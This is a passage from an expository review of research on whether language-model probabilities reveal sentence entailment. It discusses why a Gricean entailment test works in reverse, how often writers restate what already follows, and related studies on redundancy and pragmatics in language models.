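Copying can produce the reversal only if it makes models overestimate p(yy) by a larger factor for non-entailed hypotheses than for entailed ones. This could happen if the non-entailed hypotheses are longer or use rarer words. If the factor were the same for every sentence, all the scores would fall equally and the ROC-AUC would not change. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors in the models' probabilities could, in principle, explain the reversal whatever the training text was like, but they do not measure how large those errors are.

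### Another way to read entailment from probabilities

In *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023) looked at what a model predicts after each of two sentences, u and v, rather than at whether one sentence follows the other. They had a language model write 20 continuations of each sentence, up to 20 tokens long, and measured how well each continuation fits after both sentences. They took u to entail v if the continuations of v generally fit u better than the continuations of u fit v.

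Liu and colleagues reason that if u entails v, anything that follows from v also follows from u. In their example, "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" entails "A dog is barking", and "Therefore, I can't sleep" is a natural continuation of both. They admit that many continuations add facts that follow from neither sentence, so not all of them work like this. Their argument requires only that consequences are common enough among continuations to determine the result.

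They tested the method only on pairs labeled "entailment" in SNLI, another crowd-written dataset. The task was to identify which sentence entailed the other, which the four-term test does not check. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama-1 model, accuracy ranged from 63.6 to 65.9%, depending on how they measured the distance between sets of continuations, compared with 50% for guessing. The method never requires a model to repeat a sentence, so it avoids the most troublesome term in the entailment score, but it cannot determine whether one sentence in an arbitrary pair entails the other at all.

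Liu and colleagues used two baselines that bear on the reversal. One guessed that u entails v if v was a likelier continuation of u than u was of v, and the other if the text uv was likelier than vu. Like the flipped test, both treat a likely continuation as a sign of entailment. Liu and colleagues report beating chance by 15.7% and these baselines by 9.3%. If these are percentage points, the baselines were right about 56% of the time, on data without any contradictions. This only weakly supports the flipped direction, because an entailed sentence is often more general and may be likelier in any context.

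### Evidence from newer models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the four-term test on newer models, but several studies have examined related questions. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) tested whether two 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models gave higher probability to correct statements about parts and wholes than to the same statements reversed, using pairs similar to "a wheel is part of a car" and "a car is part of a wheel". The models favored the correct version about 75% of the time. This shows sensitivity to an asymmetric relation between things named in one sentence, whereas entailment is a relation between two sentences.

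Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, came closer to the original design. "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one. They measured how strongly 36 models preferred a follow-up saying "easier" to one saying "harder". Then they replaced "let alone" with "or", which removes the implication, and counted a success only if the preference was stronger with "let alone". Most models below about 400 million parameters did no better than chance, while a few of about that size exceeded 90%. Pythia-12b, which Merrill and colleagues had also followed through training, learned the construction's meaning well after its grammar.

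The follow-up sentences stay the same while the premise changes, so their wording cannot explain this result. The same control would strengthen the four-term test. But Scivetti and colleagues compared entailed sentences with contradictions. The original theory and the flipped test agree on those cases, so the findings do not show which is right about neutral pairs.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, studied the Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen3 model families. In one test, they compared a specific statement, such as "A Golden Retriever is a dog", with a broader consequence, "A Golden Retriever is a mammal". If probabilities reflected how likely statements are to be true, the second should never be less probable than the first. The smallest Gemma-3 model, with 270 million parameters, gave the broader statement a higher probability in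 64.7% of cases, but the 12-billion-parameter version did so in only 30.1%. The other families showed a similar trend.

Richardson and colleagues caution that this does not mean larger models reason worse. Larger models may be better at predicting what people choose to say, since someone describing a Golden Retriever is more likely to call it a dog than a mammal. This explanation fits the assumption that Gricean speakers prefer informative sentences, while the flipped results on crowd-written pairs count against the assumption that they avoid redundancy. The two findings are compatible because Richardson and colleagues scored each statement separately, so the broader statement never followed the specific one that would have made it redundant.

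## Why did the test work backwards?

The original test relies on speakers avoiding redundancy, so Merrill and colleagues checked whether real writers avoid it. They then tried two modified versions of the Gricean speaker, one that allows for listeners who miss things and one in which a premise makes its conclusion easier to process. The reversal could also come from errors in the models' probabilities rather than from human speech.

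### How often do writers state what already follows?

Merrill and colleagues took runs of six consecutive sentences from six text sources. The first five sentences were the premise and the sixth was the hypothesis. They used two classifiers, built on the language models T5 and RoBERTa, to label whether the premise entailed the hypothesis. They kept the pairs that both classifiers labelled as entailment, then removed mistakes by hand.

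| Source | Entailed sentences |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.24% |
| Books | 0.27% |
| Reuters news | 0.38% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.50% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 0.82% |
| Multi-News | 1.88% |

The true rates are probably higher. On Yahoo! Answers, RoBERTa labelled 8.16% of sentences as entailed and T5 labelled 1.63%, but they agreed on only 0.82%. The manual check was also strict. It removed a sentence stating that a motoring club's membership "currently stands over 230,000" because the premise had "around 230,000".

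About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated something the premise had already said, and another 36% were summaries or conclusions. These percentages match 20 and 16 out of 45 pairs, so the sample was probably small. One repetition came from a Yelp reviewer who complained that a beer "contained a FREAKING lemon" and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another reviewer called a restaurant's oysters too watery and lacking in substance, then concluded, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters." That conclusion is weaker than the details before it, so it gives the reader no new facts.

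A Gricean speaker would produce far fewer such sentences. Merrill and colleagues assumed that the speaker could always replace an entailed sentence with one of the same length that conveys 10 nats of new information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Both sentences take equal effort, so with α at 1 the speaker would choose the entailed one at most exp(−10) times as often, or about 4.5 times in 100,000. The observed rates are roughly 50 to 400 times higher.

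The assumption of 10 nats is based on Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries at least 0.4 nats per character, which gives 12 nats for a sentence of 30 characters. Shannon's figure includes choices of wording that don't affect meaning. If only half the information were about meaning, the same sentence would carry 6 nats and the limit would rise to about 0.25%, close to the rate in Wikipedia. But most written sentences are much longer than 30 characters, so the comparison probably holds.

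The corpus study is therefore good evidence that writers don't strictly avoid redundancy. But it doesn't by itself predict a reversal, because the test compares individual sentences and the study measured only the combined share of entailed ones. Suppose 1% of the continuations of some text are entailed. If that 1% is spread evenly over 100 possible sentences and the other 99% over a million, each entailed sentence is about 100 times likelier than each of the others. If the 1% is instead spread over a million sentences and the 99% over 100, each entailed sentence is about a million times less likely than each of the others.

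Conversation seems to contain even more redundancy than writing. In *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, Walker had earlier analysed 55 dialogues from a financial advice radio programme and found that about 12% of utterances were redundant. Besides entailment, her definition covers anything that an earlier utterance presupposes or implies, and it includes speakers repeating each other, so the 12% is not directly comparable with the rates in the table.

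Walker identified three functions of these utterances. Some show that the speaker has understood and accepted something, as when the caller repeated the host's words "Without penalty." Others draw attention to a fact that the listener already knows, as in "Let's walk along Walnut St. It's shorter." The rest spell out a consequence. When a caller mentioned having a company pension, the host replied that the caller was therefore not eligible for a certain retirement account, which followed from a rule the host had just stated. Walker argued that such remarks look wasteful only if we assume that listeners remember everything, draw every inference and accept whatever they hear.

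### Repeating in case the listener missed it

The first modified speaker allows for listeners who miss things. Merrill and colleagues took the idea from *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019), which studied how people identify objects. Speakers often say "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would be enough. In Degen and colleagues' model, a word can fit an object more or less well instead of being simply true or false of it. If "small" is an unreliable guide, adding "blue" reduces the risk that the listener chooses the wrong pin.

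Merrill and colleagues assumed that a listener has some chance of failing to interpret each whole sentence. If that chance is one in ten, saying something twice reduces the risk of missing it to one in a hundred. Repetition is then worth the extra words when the information matters, so a sentence can be useful even though the text already entails it.

This speaker breaks the original test, but a small change repairs it. The modified score repeats the first sentence n times in every term:

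log p(xⁿy) − log p(xⁿ$) − log p(yⁿ⁺¹) + log p(yⁿ$)

Here xⁿ means x written n times in a row, so n = 1 gives the original score. After many repetitions the listener has almost certainly taken in x, and the speaker has no more reason to guard against the listener missing it. The listener may still miss y, so y is expected to add less information, but entailed pairs still end up at 0. If this kind of repetition caused the reversal, the modified score should work in the original direction.

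With n = 5, higher scores still indicated entailment on RTE and on a validation set of 9,815 MNLI pairs, and the modified score detected it better than the unmodified one. Merrill and colleagues suspected that the improvement came from the longer input, since a language model does more computation for every token it processes. As a control, they replaced the repetitions with enough blank spaces to add the same number of tokens. The blank spaces also improved on the unmodified score, and on many datasets they did nearly as well as repetition. Merrill and colleagues concluded that the extra computation probably explains the gain.

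The experiment is a weaker test of human repetition than it seems, because the modified score includes the probability of a sentence occurring six times in a row. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) found that Pythia models that had fallen into a loop became more likely to continue it with each repetition. After five copies of a sentence, a model may give a sixth a probability close to 1, however long or complicated the sentence is. The last two terms of the score would then no longer measure the cost of y. The result doesn't support the idea that the reversal happened because people repeat themselves to guard against being misheard, but it can't firmly rule it out.

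### Premises that make their conclusions easier

The second modified speaker is meant to account for summaries and conclusions. For a Gricean speaker, the cost of a sentence is the same wherever it occurs. Merrill and colleagues suggested that a good explanation makes its conclusion easier to process, so the cost of y should depend on what came before. They defined the saving as

Δ(x, y) = c(y) − c(y | x),

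where c(y) is the ordinary cost of y and c(y | x) is its cost after x. The costs in the entailment score then no longer cancel, and the score becomes

E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y).

The original test was designed to measure E(x, y). The second term is the saving from the premise, and the third is the saving when y follows a copy of itself.

These reductions in cost can reverse the order of the scores. In the earlier example, the neutral pair "John has a cat" followed by "John has a dog" scored 2.8, while an entailed pair scored 0. Suppose the premise of an entailed pair reduces the cost of its hypothesis by 4, the premise of the neutral pair doesn't reduce the cost of its hypothesis at all, and repeating either hypothesis reduces its cost by 5.

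| | E(x, y) | Δ(x, y) | Δ(y, y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed pair | 0 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Neutral pair | 2.8 | 0 | 5 | −2.2 |

The entailed pair now has the higher score, as in the flipped test. These values are invented, but they show how large the effect must be. If both hypotheses gain equally from repetition, the entailed one must gain over 2.8 more from its premise than the neutral one does. A gain of 2.8 makes a sentence about 16 times more likely relative to stopping.

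Some independent evidence suggests that the effort of producing an utterance depends on context. Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026), in *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, used language models to generate other ways that speakers in recorded conversations could have expressed the same intention. They then compared how well several measures of effort predicted what the speakers actually said. Surprisal, the negative log-probability of the words in their context, predicted this better than length or any other measure they compared.

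But those alternatives all conveyed the same message, whereas the entailment test compares sentences with different meanings. Using surprisal to measure processing effort would also make the explanation circular, because surprisal is calculated from the probabilities the account is supposed to explain. The account needs a measure of effort that does not depend on those probabilities.

Merrill and colleagues tested one consequence of the idea by adding irrelevant sentences to the premise. For example, "Olivia lives in Paris. James lives in Tokyo" still entails "Olivia lives in France", but the sentence about James might make the conclusion harder to anticipate. If so, the score should fall as the number of irrelevant sentences rises. Under the original theory, the score should not change, because the premise still entails the conclusion. The score fell in all the models of about 70 billion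 parameters, while smaller models gave inconsistent results.

The researchers call this weak evidence. Distractors also put more distance between the hypothesis and the words related to it, so a model that merely associates Paris with France might behave the same way. The explanation of the reversal also requires distractors to narrow the gap between entailed and neutral pairs, which the experiment could not show because it covered only entailed pairs.

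The result also fits poorly with Walker's hypothesis that speakers spell out a consequence more often when the inference is hard, because the listener might otherwise miss it. If so, a distractor that made the inference harder should have made the conclusion more likely. Both ideas could be true of different conclusions, but they predict opposite effects of difficulty.

A full explanation should also cover why the original test worked better on some constructions, including connectives and numbers. For connectives, Merrill and colleagues point out that both hypotheses introduce someone new. After "I saw James", a listener has no reason to think about Olivia, so the premise does little to prepare for either "I saw James or Olivia" or "I saw James and Olivia". With so little effect from the premise, the order would be the one the original theory predicts. This does not explain the results for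 numbers, because "At least one of the crops failed" introduces nothing new after "At least two of the crops failed".

The account also doesn't specify what determines c(y | x), so one can choose its values to fit almost any pattern of scores. And although it makes conclusions easier to say, it gives the speaker no reason to say them, since an entailed sentence still carries no information. One possible reason, which Merrill and colleagues mention but don't model, is that redundancy can convey something beyond the literal meaning. The reviewer who insisted on the lemon may have been expressing frustration rather than reporting the contents of the glass.

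### Errors in the models' probabilities

Both modified speakers assume that the models' probabilities reflect how people write. The most obvious reason to doubt this is the models' tendency to copy. Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and always chose the most likely next token. In 82% of cases the output became repetitive, which human writing rarely does. This figure does not measure the error in p(yy), because always choosing the most likely token encourages loops.

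Some of the tendency could still come from the training text, which contains duplicated passages and boilerplate. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models of similar size trained on the same collection of text. Starting from two random tokens, Pythia models often settled into repeating a single token, while GPT-Neo, RWKV and Mamba models rarely did. Models that differ this much can't all be reproducing the statistics of the same text. But the comparison covers only very short contexts, and a few more tokens can change the pattern.

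Errors in p(yy) probably don't fully explain the result. The larger weights in the regression were on log p(xy) and log p(x$), which involve no repeated sentence, and their direction was still flipped. If errors are responsible, models must also misestimate how likely people are to continue with an entailed sentence, perhaps because the models copy individual words from the premise.

### Do language models avoid redundancy?

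Recent experiments suggest that models learn to avoid some kinds of redundancy. In *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025) adapted a children's test in which one of two answers breaks a rule of conversation. For example, when asked about a best friend, one speaker says, "He goes to my school", and the other says, "He wears clothes." Askari and colleagues counted a model as correct if it gave the sensible answer the higher probability.

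On the redundancy items, models trained on fewer than 10 million words were right 47% of the time on average, and those trained on fewer than 100 million were right 59%. OLMo-1B, trained on 3 trillion tokens, reached 83%, compared with 78% for eight children aged about six or seven. But "He wears clothes" is redundant because everyone knows people wear clothes, not because the preceding text entails it. A model could also prefer the other answer because people say it more often.

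Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, examined redundancy within a text by having 12 models complete sentences such as "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or ...". Saying "France" again is redundant after a plain list of countries, but informative if the earlier text said that she would go to France or Spain for physics, or to Germany or France for maths. People repeated the country in 72% of the informative cases and 28% of the redundant ones. Most models with more than about 400 million parameters also repeated it mainly when it was informative, whereas the smallest Pythia model tended to copy the last country mentioned.

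Boguraev and colleagues traced the difference in Llama-2 7B to induction heads, components that copy earlier patterns. These heads attended strongly to the relevant "France" in the informative case but not in the redundant one. Copying in larger models is therefore selective, which makes indiscriminate repetition a less plausible explanation for the reversal. Surface patterns still affected the models, which were much more sensitive than people to whether the countries appeared in the same order as before.

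Models are less successful when the informative continuation is also unusual. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, drew on experiments in which people read about someone digging a hole with a shovel or a fork. If the text has introduced the digger as a surprising person, readers tend to find the fork easier to process by the end of the sentence. They tested nine models on four kinds of context that should favour the unusual word. A surprising protagonist made "fork" more probable than a boring one did, but in every model and every kind of context, the predictable word was still more likely on average.

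They point out that many unusual tools would suit a surprising person, so no single one becomes more likely than a shovel. Something similar could contribute to the reversal. A writer may be far more likely to add something new than to restate something the premise entails, yet each particular new sentence may be less likely than an entailed one because there are so many new things to say. The entailment score corrects for sentences that are rare everywhere, but not for sentences that just don't fit the premise's topic well.

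Models also differ from people in what they infer from redundant remarks. If someone says that Anahita thanked her boss and then adds, "And hey, guess what, she meant it!", listeners may conclude that Anahita's thanks are not usually sincere. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that people draw such conclusions more readily when the speaker stresses the obvious remark or when the remark implies something unflattering. Of the ten models they tested, mainly the large ones did so, and mostly when they reasoned step by step before answering. Chi and colleagues excluded remarks that the context strictly entailed, so their evidence is about obvious remarks, not entailment. A model may also assign realistic probabilities to such remarks without drawing the inference that led a person to make them.

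None of these experiments compares an entailed sentence with a neutral one after the same premise, so they can't show whether the reversal comes from human writing or from the models. One way to find out would be to train a neural language model on text from the 2022 simulation, whose simulated speakers avoid redundancy. If the model still gave entailed sentences higher scores than neutral ones where the true probabilities did not, the error would have to come from the model.
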